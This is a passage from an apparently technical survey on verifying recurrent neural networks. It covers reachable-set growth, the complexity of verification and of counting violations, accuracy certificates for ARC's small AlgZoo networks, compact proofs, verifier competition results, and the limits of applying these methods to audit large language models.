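| −1 | 1 to 3 | 8 | 89 | 987 | 10,946 |

With a weight of −0.5 and narrow inputs, the network is a contraction, and its state stays above 0.9 after the first step. The neuron never comes close to switching off, so the analysis needs only one set, however long the sequence is.

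**With weight −1 and narrow inputs**, the state is close to 2 after one step. The second pre-activation is the difference between two numbers close to 2, so it can have either sign and the set splits. The state is then zero or close to zero, and the next input brings it back to about 2 without a split. The number of sets therefore doubles every second step. The network isn't a contraction, so small uncertainties add up, and from step 41 onwards they are large enough to cause splits at the odd steps as well.

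**Wide inputs.** With either weight, a set on which the neuron is active always splits at the next step into one active set and one inactive set. A set on which the neuron has just switched off produces only an active set, because the state is zero and the input is at least 1. The number of sets at each step is therefore the sum of the numbers at the two steps before it. This is the Fibonacci rule (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), under which the number of sets grows by a factor of about 1.618 per step.

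Contraction keeps the number of sets from growing only if the inputs vary little enough. It limits how far apart the states can be, but a set still splits if a neuron's input is positive for some of its states and negative for others. With wide input ranges, the contracting network produces exactly as many sets as the other network.

Both patterns of growth also occur in the speaker-recognition experiment. Points 10 and 22 have the same counts as the narrow inputs with weight −1. Point 24's counts are the Fibonacci numbers 3, 34, 377 and 4,181, which match the wide-input counts with a delay of two steps. Point 21's count is twice a Fibonacci number at each of the four lengths. A single neuron that tends to switch itself off may therefore cause most of the growth, although the counts alone are not enough to prove it.

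There can be far fewer sets than the number of unstable neurons would allow. With wide inputs, the neuron is unstable at 19 of the 20 steps, which would allow 2^19 = 524,288 sets, but only 10,946 occur. A neuron that is unstable over the whole reachable set can be stable on many pieces of that set. With narrow inputs and weight −1, however, the neuron is unstable at ten steps and all 2^10 = 1,024 sets occur.

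A longer sequence usually also makes the input set larger. NNV's tutorial on recurrent networks perturbs each step independently, as Tran's team did. In the speaker-recognition experiment, an attacker can therefore vary 200 numbers over five steps and 800 over twenty. If the same perturbation had to apply at every step, the attacker could vary only 40 numbers at any sequence length, and there would probably be fewer sets.

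### The problem is NP-complete

Deciding whether a feedforward ReLU network can violate a linear property is NP-complete, as Jacoby and colleagues note. The same is true of a ReLU recurrent network over T steps, provided that T counts towards the size of the problem, or in technical terms, that T is written in unary, as T marks in a row. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP.

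The problem is in NP because the network can be unrolled. Akintunde and colleagues prove that a recurrent network computes the same function over T steps as its unrolled feedforward version, and with T in unary this version is only polynomially larger than the original problem. A proposed solution can consist of dT bits that record which neurons are active at each step. With these bits fixed, solving a linear program determines in polynomial time whether any allowed input produces this pattern and violates the property. The argument fails if T is written in binary, because a million takes only 20 binary digits but the unrolled network needs a million copies of the layer.

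To see that the problem is as hard as any in NP, we can turn a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Let the network read one number between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For the clause above, use the neuron

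ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c).

Each clause neuron outputs 1 if its clause is violated and 0 if it is satisfied. But the inputs can also be fractions, and setting them all to 0.5 would make every clause neuron zero. To prevent such inputs from giving a zero output, the network adds a penalty x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output y is the sum of all clause neurons and penalties. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the inputs are a true/false assignment that satisfies every clause. A verifier that can tell whether y ever reaches zero can therefore solve 3-SAT.

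A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m neurons and one time step. A network that reads one number at a time can do the same if it first stores the n numbers in n additional neurons, which takes n steps. The problem is therefore hard even when each input is a single number, as long as both the hidden size and the sequence length can grow.

More complicated properties can be even harder to verify. Hosseini and Lomuscio cite a result about feedforward agents and properties written in computation tree logic, which can combine statements about all possible futures with statements about some of them. Verifying such properties, even over a limited number of steps, is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

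NP-completeness describes how the worst case grows over all networks, and doesn't determine how long any particular network takes. It also doesn't imply that the time has to be exponential, because it is compatible with an algorithm whose running time grows like 2^√d, much more slowly than 2^d. Jacoby's team make a stronger claim when they write that the worst case requires a number of operations exponential in the number of neurons.

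Until recently, a standard reason to believe the stronger claim was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT requires exponential time. Since the network above has only 2n + m neurons, a much faster verifier would also have solved 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. In October 2026, however, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lower bounds for verification that relied on the hypothesis have lost that support.

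The NP-hardness result still holds because it does not depend on the hypothesis. Whether any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm also remains open. The refutation does not immediately provide a faster verifier either. Translating a network into a 3-SAT formula requires variables for the binary digits of the network's weights and intermediate values, so the formula can have far more variables than the network has neurons. An algorithm that is subexponential in the number of variables could therefore still take more than 2^d steps.

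## Can a small network be certified to compute its task correctly?

Existing methods can prove statements about a small network's behavior on its whole task, but these are usually weaker than "always correct". Most published certificates concern small perturbations of one input. The *AlgZoo* networks, which ARC released in January 2026, allow a harder test because their tasks have exact definitions. ARC has studied three of them closely. Each has one recurrent layer of ReLU neurons and no biases, reads a sequence of real numbers, and should output the position of the second-largest. The accuracies below assume that the numbers are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

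| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers read | Accuracy | Random inputs per error | Best hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.992% | 13,000 | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 67 | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 21 | 99%, with 22 neurons |

The statement "this network always gives the right position" is false for all three trained networks. To check it on the largest one, a user would split the task into 90 cases, one for each way to place the largest and second-largest numbers. Each case needs a query for each of the nine wrong labels, which makes 810 queries, all with linear conditions on inputs and outputs.

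A complete verifier would eventually return a counterexample, but testing a few dozen random inputs would probably produce one too. The verifier would also give the same verdict for a network that was wrong half the time. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that a yes-or-no verdict can't rank two networks that both fail.

Two weaker statements are more useful. One is correctness with a margin, meaning the network is right whenever the second-largest number differs from every other number by more than some δ. The other is a proved lower bound on accuracy, such as "right on at least 95 percent of inputs from this distribution".

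### Accuracy from an exact partition

An exact reachability analysis divides the inputs into regions where the network's output is affine. Within each region, the inputs that the network gets wrong form polyhedra. Adding up the probabilities of these polyhedra across all regions gives the exact error rate.

One example is the two-neuron network that picks the smaller of two numbers, which was proved correct with four star sets. ARC set its weights by hand after analysing the trained 10-parameter network. Changing the upper-right recurrent weight, which carries neuron 2's value to neuron 1, from 1 to 1.1 creates a fifth region. If x0 is positive, neuron 2 is zero after the first step and the change has no effect. If x0 is negative, neuron 2 holds −x0, and the pre-activations at the second step are x1 − 1.1·x0 and x0 − x1. Both are positive in the new region, where x1 lies between 1.1·x0 and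 x0.

| Inputs | Active at step 2 | y2 − y1 | Share of inputs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 > 0, x1 > x0 | neuron 1 | 2(x0 − x1) | 12.5% | none |
| x0 > 0, x1 < x0 | neuron 2 | 2(x0 − x1) | 37.5% | none |
| x0 < 0, x1 > x0 | neuron 1 | 2.2·x0 − 2·x1 | 37.5% | none |
| x0 < 0, 1.1·x0 < x1 < x0 | both | 4.2·x0 − 4·x1 | 0.76% | 0.39% |
| x0 < 0, x1 < 1.1·x0 | neuron 2 | 2(x0 − x1) | 11.74% | none |

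In the fourth region x1 is the smaller number, so y2 − y1 should be positive, but it is negative when x1 is greater than 1.05·x0. The network is therefore wrong throughout the wedge where x0 is negative and x1 lies between 1.05·x0 and x0. For example, with inputs −2 and −2.05, it selects −2 instead of −2.05.

A pair of independent standard normal numbers is equally likely to point in any direction of the plane, so the probability of a wedge is its angle divided by 2π. The lines x1 = x0 and x1 = 1.05·x0 meet at an angle of arctan(0.05/2.05), or 0.0244 radians. The error rate is therefore 0.39 percent and the accuracy 99.61 percent. Random sampling would need about 26,000 inputs to estimate this error rate with a standard error one tenth as large as the rate itself.

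An unfinished analysis still gives a lower bound on accuracy. The four regions without errors contain 99.24 percent of the inputs, so the accuracy is at least that high even if the network is wrong on every input in the fifth.

The same table certifies that the network is right whenever both inputs lie between −3 and 3 and differ by more than a margin of 1/7. About 8 percent of normally distributed pairs are closer together than that, roughly twenty times as many as the network gets wrong.

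No fixed margin works for unbounded inputs. In a network without biases, multiplying every input by 100 multiplies every logit by 100 and leaves the label unchanged. The error on −2 and −2.05 is therefore also an error on −200 and −205. ARC's networks have no biases either, so a margin for them must either grow with the size of the inputs or apply only to inputs of limited size.

### The trained networks

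ARC analysed its trained 10-parameter network in the same way. It first rescaled the neurons so that the input weights became 1 and −1, which doesn't change the network's function. The plane then divides into six regions, and in each one the second logit minus the first is a0·x0 − a1·x1, where a0 and a1 are positive. In four regions, comparing a0 with a1 is enough to rule out errors.

In the other two regions, a0 and a1 agree to within about one part in 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore tilted from the diagonal by about 1/4,096 radians in each region. Adding the two angles and dividing by 2π gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which agrees with the measured rate.

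An exact calculation should also be easy for the 32-parameter network. It has at most 2 · 8 · 14 = 224 regions, by the counting argument from the previous section, and each region is a cone in three-dimensional space. The probability of a cone is the fraction of a sphere's area that it cuts out, which has a simple formula. ARC instead used approximate symmetries of the weights to reduce the number of cases.

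The 432-parameter network is difficult because it could have up to about 10^33 regions and because the probability of a cone in ten dimensions has no simple formula.

A verifier can avoid listing every region by stopping once its bounds are tight enough to decide the question. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) do this for feedforward ReLU networks in *BaB-prob*. Their program starts with all inputs in one branch and splits branches by the sign of an unstable neuron. For each branch, it uses linear bound propagation to calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that an input belongs to the branch and satisfies the property. Adding these bounds over all branches gives bounds for the whole network. The program keeps splitting the branch with the widest gap between its bounds until the total bounds are tight enough. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and complete.

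When the inputs are normally distributed, each limit is the probability that a Gaussian vector satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Software usually approximates such probabilities when the list is long, so a strict proof would also need to bound the numerical error.

One could apply this method to the 432-parameter network by unrolling the network and finding an upper bound on the probability of each of the 810 possible errors. The sum of these bounds is an upper bound on the error rate. Getting a useful bound could take a very large number of splits, because the network has 160 neuron evaluations and relaxation works poorly on tasks that require memory.

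### Why counting violations is hard

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues prove that finding the share of inputs that violate a property, which they call the violation rate, is #P-complete when the inputs come from a finite grid. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions exist, where each proposed solution is easy to check. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and therefore at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, because a count also shows whether any solutions exist. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy. For example, a fast algorithm can determine whether a formula with two variables per clause has a solution, but counting its solutions is #P-complete.

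For real-valued inputs, the quantity to calculate is a volume. The network from the previous section that encodes a 3-SAT formula shows why this is hard too, after one change. That network's output is zero only at inputs that represent a satisfying assignment, but these are single points and have no volume. To give them volume, let the network first replace each input x by

s = clip(2x − 0.5),

where clip limits a number to the range from 0 to 1 and takes two ReLUs. Every x up to 1/4 now counts as false, and every x from 3/4 upwards counts as true. With n variables, each satisfying assignment fills a cube of volume (1/4)^n on which the output is zero. The total volume of these cubes, multiplied by 4^n, is the number of satisfying assignments. A program that could calculate the volume exactly could therefore count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula.

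Marzari and Marchesini extend the result to recurrent networks. With the current input fixed, a single step is a feedforward network whose input is the hidden state, so measuring the set of bad hidden states is already #P-hard. Like NP-completeness, this result concerns the worst case over all networks, but calculating the error rate of the two-neuron network above required five regions and one angle.

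The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues can use any complete verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains a correct input. If the box contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. In their two-input example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points (87.7 percent) violate the property.

On the two-neuron network above, this procedure would stop only because the grid is finite. The edges of the error wedge are slanted, so some boxes would always contain inputs from both inside and outside the wedge. Splitting on neurons finishes after five regions because the regions follow the slanted lines. Cutting boxes takes more work on longer sequences, since each additional input adds a dimension. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) notes that subdividing the input space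 takes exponential work in high dimensions.

Marzari and colleagues also offer a randomised version. It repeatedly cuts the box in two and keeps a random half. When the box is small enough, it counts the violations exactly and scales the result back up. It then lowers the result by a safety factor and takes the smallest value from several runs. This gives a lower bound on the violation rate that holds with high probability. Applied to the opposite property, "the answer is right", the same procedure would give a lower bound on accuracy.

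### Sampling with a guarantee

In May 2026, Marzari and Marchesini published RNN-ProVe, a probabilistic method for recurrent networks that choose an agent's actions. To leave out hidden states that never occur when the agent runs, it works in three steps:

1. During training, it records which hidden states occur in which situations, and trains a classifier to recognise hidden states that can occur.
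2. For a situation of interest, it draws hidden states at random from the whole range and keeps those the classifier accepts.
3. It runs the network on the accepted states and reports the share that leads to an undesired action.

The estimate is guaranteed to be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin ε is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, an allowance for the uncertainty of that measurement, and an allowance for the sampling in step 3. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of sample averages, an allowance of ε′ that may fail with probability δ′ requires ln(2/δ′)/(2ε′²) samples. If the measured error rate is 1 percent, about 10,400 samples for each allowance give a total margin of 5 percentage points with 99.9 percent confidence.

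Marzari and Marchesini tested networks with gated recurrent units (GRUs) on two tasks. In one, an agent crosses a grid without hitting obstacles, and in the other, two agents push a box together. The baseline adapted POPQORN's linear bounds, used the same classifier, and had a 45-minute limit.

| Task | Units | Violations | Margin at 99% confidence | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.42% | 1.0 points | 1.43% in 216 s |
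| 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.37% | 1.05 points | 13.01% in 1,051 s |
| 16 × 16 grid | 12 | 0.79% | 2.61 points | timed out |
| Box, 10 × 10 | 16 | 1.18% | 1.76 points | not applicable |
| Box, 20 × 20 | 32 | 1.73% | 2.12 points | not applicable |

Each estimate took less than 0.05 seconds, apparently excluding the classifier's training time. Without the classifier, sampling gave a violation rate of 23.87 percent on the smallest grid, mostly because of hidden states that never occur.

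In the last three rows the margin is larger than the estimate. On the 16 × 16 grid, the guarantee allows a true rate of up to 3.4 percent, so it doesn't establish the "below 1%" that the paper reports. The margin may also be too narrow. The classifier accepted about an eighth of the random states on this grid and was wrong 1.64 percent of the time on its test data. If its error rate were the same on the random states, and every error meant accepting a state that can never occur, about 13 percent of the accepted states would be such states.

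ARC's networks need no classifier, because their inputs are independent and any sequence can occur. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2.6 million random runs are enough to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points with 99 percent confidence. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so the whole test takes a few seconds on a laptop. Sampling is therefore the better method when accuracy is all that matters.

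Sampling is much less practical for rare errors, because an error with probability p takes about 1/p runs to see once. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see it. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

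### Does checking every region explain the network?

ARC wants to estimate a network's accuracy from its structure instead of its behaviour on examples. It calls these estimates mechanistic and judges them by two criteria.

Under the compute criterion, a mechanistic estimate should have a mean squared error no larger than that of random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about the network, can always achieve this. To prevent a method from succeeding by luck, ARC tests it on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights.

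Surprise accounting gives a criterion for full understanding. It adds up, in bits, how surprising each check in an explanation is and how surprising the network's accuracy remains given that explanation. The explanation counts as full understanding if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For the 10-parameter network, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons in the four safe regions, and about 22 for the two near-equalities. The total of about 40 is plausible for this network, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal.

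ARC argues that checking the regions of a much deeper network one at a time would meet neither criterion. If each weight takes 32 bits, the 432-parameter network holds 13,824 bits, and training cannot have put more optimisation into it than that. Checking a million regions at one bit each would use far more bits.

Region-by-region analysis also takes too much compute. With 1,000 runs, sampling estimates this network's accuracy with a typical error of 0.7 percentage points. With the same compute, a region-by-region analysis could cover at most about a thousand regions. It would have to use a default guess for the rest, because a mechanistic method is not allowed to assume that unchecked inputs resemble the checked ones.

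If a verifier proves that a network is right on at least 95 percent of inputs, that is true even if the proof is long and doesn't explain how the network works. A mechanistic estimate gives no such guarantee for a particular network, because ARC only requires the error to be small on average. ARC also doesn't require people to understand its explanations, which it says could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself.

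The reply is convincing for the networks with 10 and 32 parameters, because an exact analysis takes little compute and answers the question. For the 432-parameter network, ARC's point about the compute required probably rules out listing every region, but not a proof that handles many regions together.

### Proofs that use an explanation

An explanation of how a network works can shorten such a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers, which use attention instead of recurrence, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 16.8 million possible sequences, so running a network on all of them proves its accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared this method with proofs that rely on how the networks work.

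| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Also check only the worst case in each group of similar sequences | about 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same without the "mean+diff" trick | about 2^21 | 34.9% |

The networks give more attention weight to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. The second proof uses the structure of the attention layer to show that a network is correct on a sequence if it is correct on certain simple sequences built from that sequence's numbers. This reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points.

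The third proof uses more of the explanation. A network's attention to a number depends mainly on the size of that number and hardly on the last number in the sequence, so the proof checks only the worst case among all sufficiently small numbers instead of each one. It also finds the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which takes less computation than checking every combination but loosens the bound. The "mean+diff" trick reduces this loosening. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising f and g separately takes less computation, but it allows y to have one value in f and another in g. The trick moves the average effect of y in g to f before minimising, so the mismatch loosens the bound less. Relaxing a recurrent network loosens bounds in a similar way when it drops the dependence of a state on the inputs that produced it.

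A variant of the third proof also replaces the matrix that determines attention with its strongest component, which is about 620 times as strong as the next, and bounds the effect of the rest. It proves an average accuracy of 67.5 percent.

Gross and colleagues found that proofs gave tighter bounds for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, measuring accuracy by the tightness of the bound and simplicity by the length of the proof.

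The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors. When Gross and colleagues simplified each factor of the attention matrix separately, each simplification was accurate, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound useless. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate compact proofs with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal values into simpler features across many layers at once. It obtains a meaningful bound for a single layer but not for a whole model.

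### The 432-parameter challenge

ARC has challenged researchers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network mechanistically, using no more compute than sampling does. ARC's own analysis explains part of the network. Neurons 2 and 4 approximately form the two-neuron network from the section on hybrid-system tools, which tracks the largest number so far. Neuron 7 approximately computes the largest number so far minus the latest input. Neurons 1 and 6 approximately compute the same difference, but each leaves one earlier position out of the maximum. Leaving out a position changes the maximum only if that position holds the largest number, in which case the maximum becomes the second-largest number.

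If the weights were exact, one could prove these descriptions as invariants by induction. The descriptions hold only approximately for the real weights, and ARC has not bounded the resulting errors, which become more significant for the more complicated neurons. Most of the other 11 neurons are more densely connected and harder to interpret. A compact proof would have to replace each approximate description with an inequality whose error term stays small for ten steps.

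Two readers attempted the challenge in the comments on ARC's post. One modelled four neurons as linear functions of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The model explains 99.2 percent of the variation in those neurons' values, but it leaves out how the other neurons work and how the network remembers the position of the second-largest number.

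The other reader set all inputs except the two largest to zero and found that the network then answered every case correctly, and that the activation pattern settles into a stable sequence after a large input. Fixing the patterns reduces the remaining steps to a single matrix for each pair of positions, which the reader could study with ordinary linear algebra. The verifiers use the same switched-system structure.

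An exact method might be able to prove the reader's observation about two non-zero inputs, since there are only 45 pairs of positions and each pair gives a two-dimensional problem. But the other eight numbers cause the errors on full sequences. When an ARC researcher asked for an estimate of the accuracy based on this analysis, the reader replied with further work on the matrices but no estimate. No one appears to have published a solution since.

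ARC's later results concern wide feedforward networks with random weights, a different kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a mechanistic method that outperforms sampling on these networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction, and handling trained networks to the much harder inductive step. ARC has also started a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on the method.

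Depth is still a problem. Liston's entry, *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers*, describes an estimator for networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. A purely mechanistic calculation accumulated too much error over the 32 layers, so Liston used sampling for the final answer and a mechanistic estimate at layer 22 to correct some of the sampling error.

ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random feedforward ones. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, which makes complicated structure more likely to arise by chance. ARC relates this to recurrent networks' ability to simulate Turing machines.

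## What does this imply for auditing larger sequential models?

Some obstacles to using these methods on a language model come from its size, and faster computers or better algorithms would reduce them. Others come from the operations the model performs or the questions an auditor asks, and would arise even for a model with ten neurons.

### Size

The exact methods in earlier sections handled recurrent networks with 64 neurons over ten steps, and relaxed methods handled 128 neurons over 32 steps. A recurrent language model passes far more numbers from one step to the next. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) gives the dimensions of an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model built on Mamba-2, a state-space model, in which the next state is a linear function of the old one. The model has 56 layers, each with 128 heads that each store 64 × 128 numbers. Its state therefore holds about 59 million numbers,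 roughly 900,000 times as many as the 64 neurons.

Other models mix several types of layer. Soofi S has 31.6 billion parameters, and its technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), lists 23 Mamba-2 layers, 6 attention layers and 23 mixture-of-experts layers. Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5 combines the same types of layer and has 30 billion parameters, according to *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026).

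Researchers test verifiers on much larger networks when there is no recurrence. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest whose largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. That count can overstate the difficulty, because some of the problems for this network let only a single pixel change, which probably leaves most of its neurons stable.

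Lipschitz-based certification needs less computation and scales to larger models. It multiplies together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a vector, which limits how far the scores can move when the input changes by a given amount. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that recent work has applied it to models with billions of parameters. In a recurrent network, however, the same factor is multiplied in at every step. If each step can stretch a difference by 10 percent, the bound after 1,000 steps is about 10^41 times the original difference, which is too large to certify anything. For large models, we can therefore compute only loose bounds, which are useful only for networks in which the effect of earlier inputs fades.

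### Products instead of switches

A ReLU recurrent network is piecewise affine because its weights stay fixed while it reads. A gated network changes its effective weights according to the input. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, write the state update of one layer as

h(t) = G(x(t)) · h(t−1) + v(x(t)),

where the matrix G and the vector v can depend on the current input. In some state-space models, G is constant. If the rest of such a model uses only ReLUs, the whole model is piecewise affine and the exact methods still apply. In gated models such as Mamba, G varies with the input, so the model multiplies one changing quantity by another. LSTMs do the same, and their gates are smooth curves as well.

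A single product is enough to show the difference. Let a gate g and an old state h both lie between 0 and 1, and let the new state be g·h. The tightest linear bounds are

max(0, g + h − 1) ≤ g·h ≤ min(g, h).

At g = h = 0.5, the linear bounds on the product gh allow any value from 0 to 0.5, although the true value is 0.25. Cutting the range of g into n equal parts reduces the largest error from 1/4 to 1/(4n), but never to zero. Keeping the error to at most 0.001 requires 250 parts for one product at one time step, whereas a single cut makes an unstable ReLU exact. Verifiers can still prove properties of gated networks that hold by a wide enough margin, as Lin and Hong did for small LSTMs, but no finite list of affine cases describes such a network exactly.

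The first layer of a language model is a partial exception. Its input is one of finitely many tokens, so G and v in the formula above take finitely many values. The layer is therefore a switched affine system with one mode per token, which would mean 256,000 modes for Nvidia's model. In later layers, the gate depends on numbers that reflect the whole text so far, so there is no comparable list of modes.

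Attention layers contain more products. They multiply vectors from different positions in the text to get scores, which the softmax function turns into weights by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of the exponentials. They then multiply the weights by further vectors. Mixture-of-experts layers switch between subnetworks, sending each token to a few of many. Their output can jump where the choice changes, whereas a ReLU network's output is continuous. Soofi S contains all of these operations. Hosseini and colleagues say their temporal-logic framework for agents could accommodate LSTMs and Mamba, but it assumes piecewise-linear systems, so these models would first need a piecewise-linear approximation.

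### How hard is it to verify a state-space model?

Alsmann and Lange ask whether a given state-space model accepts at least one string of symbols. Many audit questions can take this form. For example, to check that a model rejects every text containing a suspicious symbol, an auditor can ask whether it accepts any text that contains one.

For exact numbers and strings of any length, no algorithm can answer the question for every model, with or without gates. The proof uses a two-counter machine, which is as powerful as a Turing machine. The input string is a supposed record of one of the machine's runs. The model's first layer keeps the two counters as running totals, and the remaining layers check that every step was legal and that the run ended. The model therefore accepts some string exactly when the machine halts. Unlike the recurrent network that simulates a Turing machine, this model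 doesn't carry out the computation, because the input already contains it.

If the user sets a maximum input length, written in unary, the problem becomes NP-complete, as it is for ReLU recurrent networks. The products in gated models don't put it in a harder class, because a proposed solution is a string that can be checked by running the model once. Limiting the precision also makes the problem decidable. For gated models with a fixed number of bits per value, it is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. These are worst-case results and don't provide a practical verifier.

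### What current verifiers can do

Two of the top three tools in VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, accept both recurrent networks and transformers. The competition provides little evidence of how well they handle recurrence, because none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a recurrent network.

The benchmark includes two vision transformers, each with two or three layers, three attention heads and about 70,000 parameters. Soofi S has more than 400,000 times as many parameters. The team that proposed the benchmark simplified the networks to make verification feasible. It also removed images for which it could find a counterexample or easily prove robustness, so the share of problems that tools solve isn't an estimate of the transformers' robustness. The networks classify only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly, and the permitted perturbation is one step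 in an 8-bit colour value.

The table shows results for eight of the thirteen tools on the competition's main track, which had 3,373 problems. The last column also counts reported violations without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Problems solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
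| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |

The best tool solved 94 percent of the problems, but many were easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bound propagation, solved 46 percent.

The error counts matter more to an auditor. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The last column is therefore a lower bound on the number of errors. Mathematically sound methods can still give wrong answers if the program has a bug. Some benchmarks test for wrong answers directly. One hides counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find, and another encodes 3-SAT formulas with known answers as ReLU networks, much like the construction in the section on cost. Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to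 output checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Such proofs are needed more now that new verifiers are quick to write. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

Training a network to be easy to verify lowers its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen used current methods to train image classifiers for the competition. On CIFAR10, with perturbations of 8/255 of the colour range, one of them classifies 57 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can certify 35 percent. With perturbations of 2/255, a network of the same type classifies 84 percent correctly, and 66 percent can be certified. Even for these networks, about 5 percent of 60,000 verification problems were undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

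### Learning an automaton from the network

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that only has to run the network on selected strings, without analysing its arithmetic. It therefore works for LSTMs and state-space models as well as for ReLU networks. The network reads strings over a finite alphabet and accepts or rejects each one. The property to be checked is given as a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one symbol at a time. The automaton accepts every string that the network is allowed to accept. For a network that recognises XML documents, for example, it might accept only texts in which a closing tag eventually follows every opening tag.

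The method goes through these steps:

1. The learning algorithm L*, which Dana Angluin invented, queries the network on many strings and builds an automaton that agrees with the answers.
2. A model checker compares the learned automaton with the property. Both are finite, so this comparison is exact.
3. If the learned automaton accepts a forbidden string, the method runs the network on that string. If the network also accepts it, the error is real. Otherwise the learned automaton is wrong, and L* corrects it.
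4. If the learned automaton satisfies the property, the method compares it with the network on random strings. Any disagreement goes back to L*. If there is none, the method reports that it found no error.

Every error reported by Khmelnitsky and colleagues' method is one the network actually makes. They found errors faster this way than by random testing or by extracting an automaton and then checking it. If a counterexample passes through a loop in the automaton, repeating the loop often yields a family of errors, which can help identify what the network has learned wrongly.

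A report of "no error" is much weaker because it depends on the random comparison in step 4. At best, it means that errors are probably rare among strings drawn from the chosen distribution. That distribution heavily favours short strings because each string has a fixed probability of ending after each symbol. If that probability is 10 percent, only about 1 string in 38,000 has 100 symbols or more, so the test provides almost no evidence about long inputs.

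The printed formula for sample size also gives too few samples in some cases. For plain random testing, Khmelnitsky and colleagues want an error rate below ε with confidence 1 − γ, but their formula swaps ε and γ. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, it gives about 1,520 samples. A network with an error rate of 0.1 percent would pass that test about 22 percent of the time, rather than the intended maximum of 5 percent.

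Large alphabets limit the method's use on language models. L* tests every symbol from every state of the automaton, so with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, even ten states require at least 2.56 million queries. L* may also never finish if no finite automaton matches the network. The method is better suited to networks that read a small set of events or commands.

### Stating what the model should do

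The verifiers described so far need a property written as inequalities or an automaton, and nobody has defined "harmful output" in either form. Whether a text is harmful depends on its meaning, who reads it and what they do with it. This obstacle would remain even if the model had only ten neurons.

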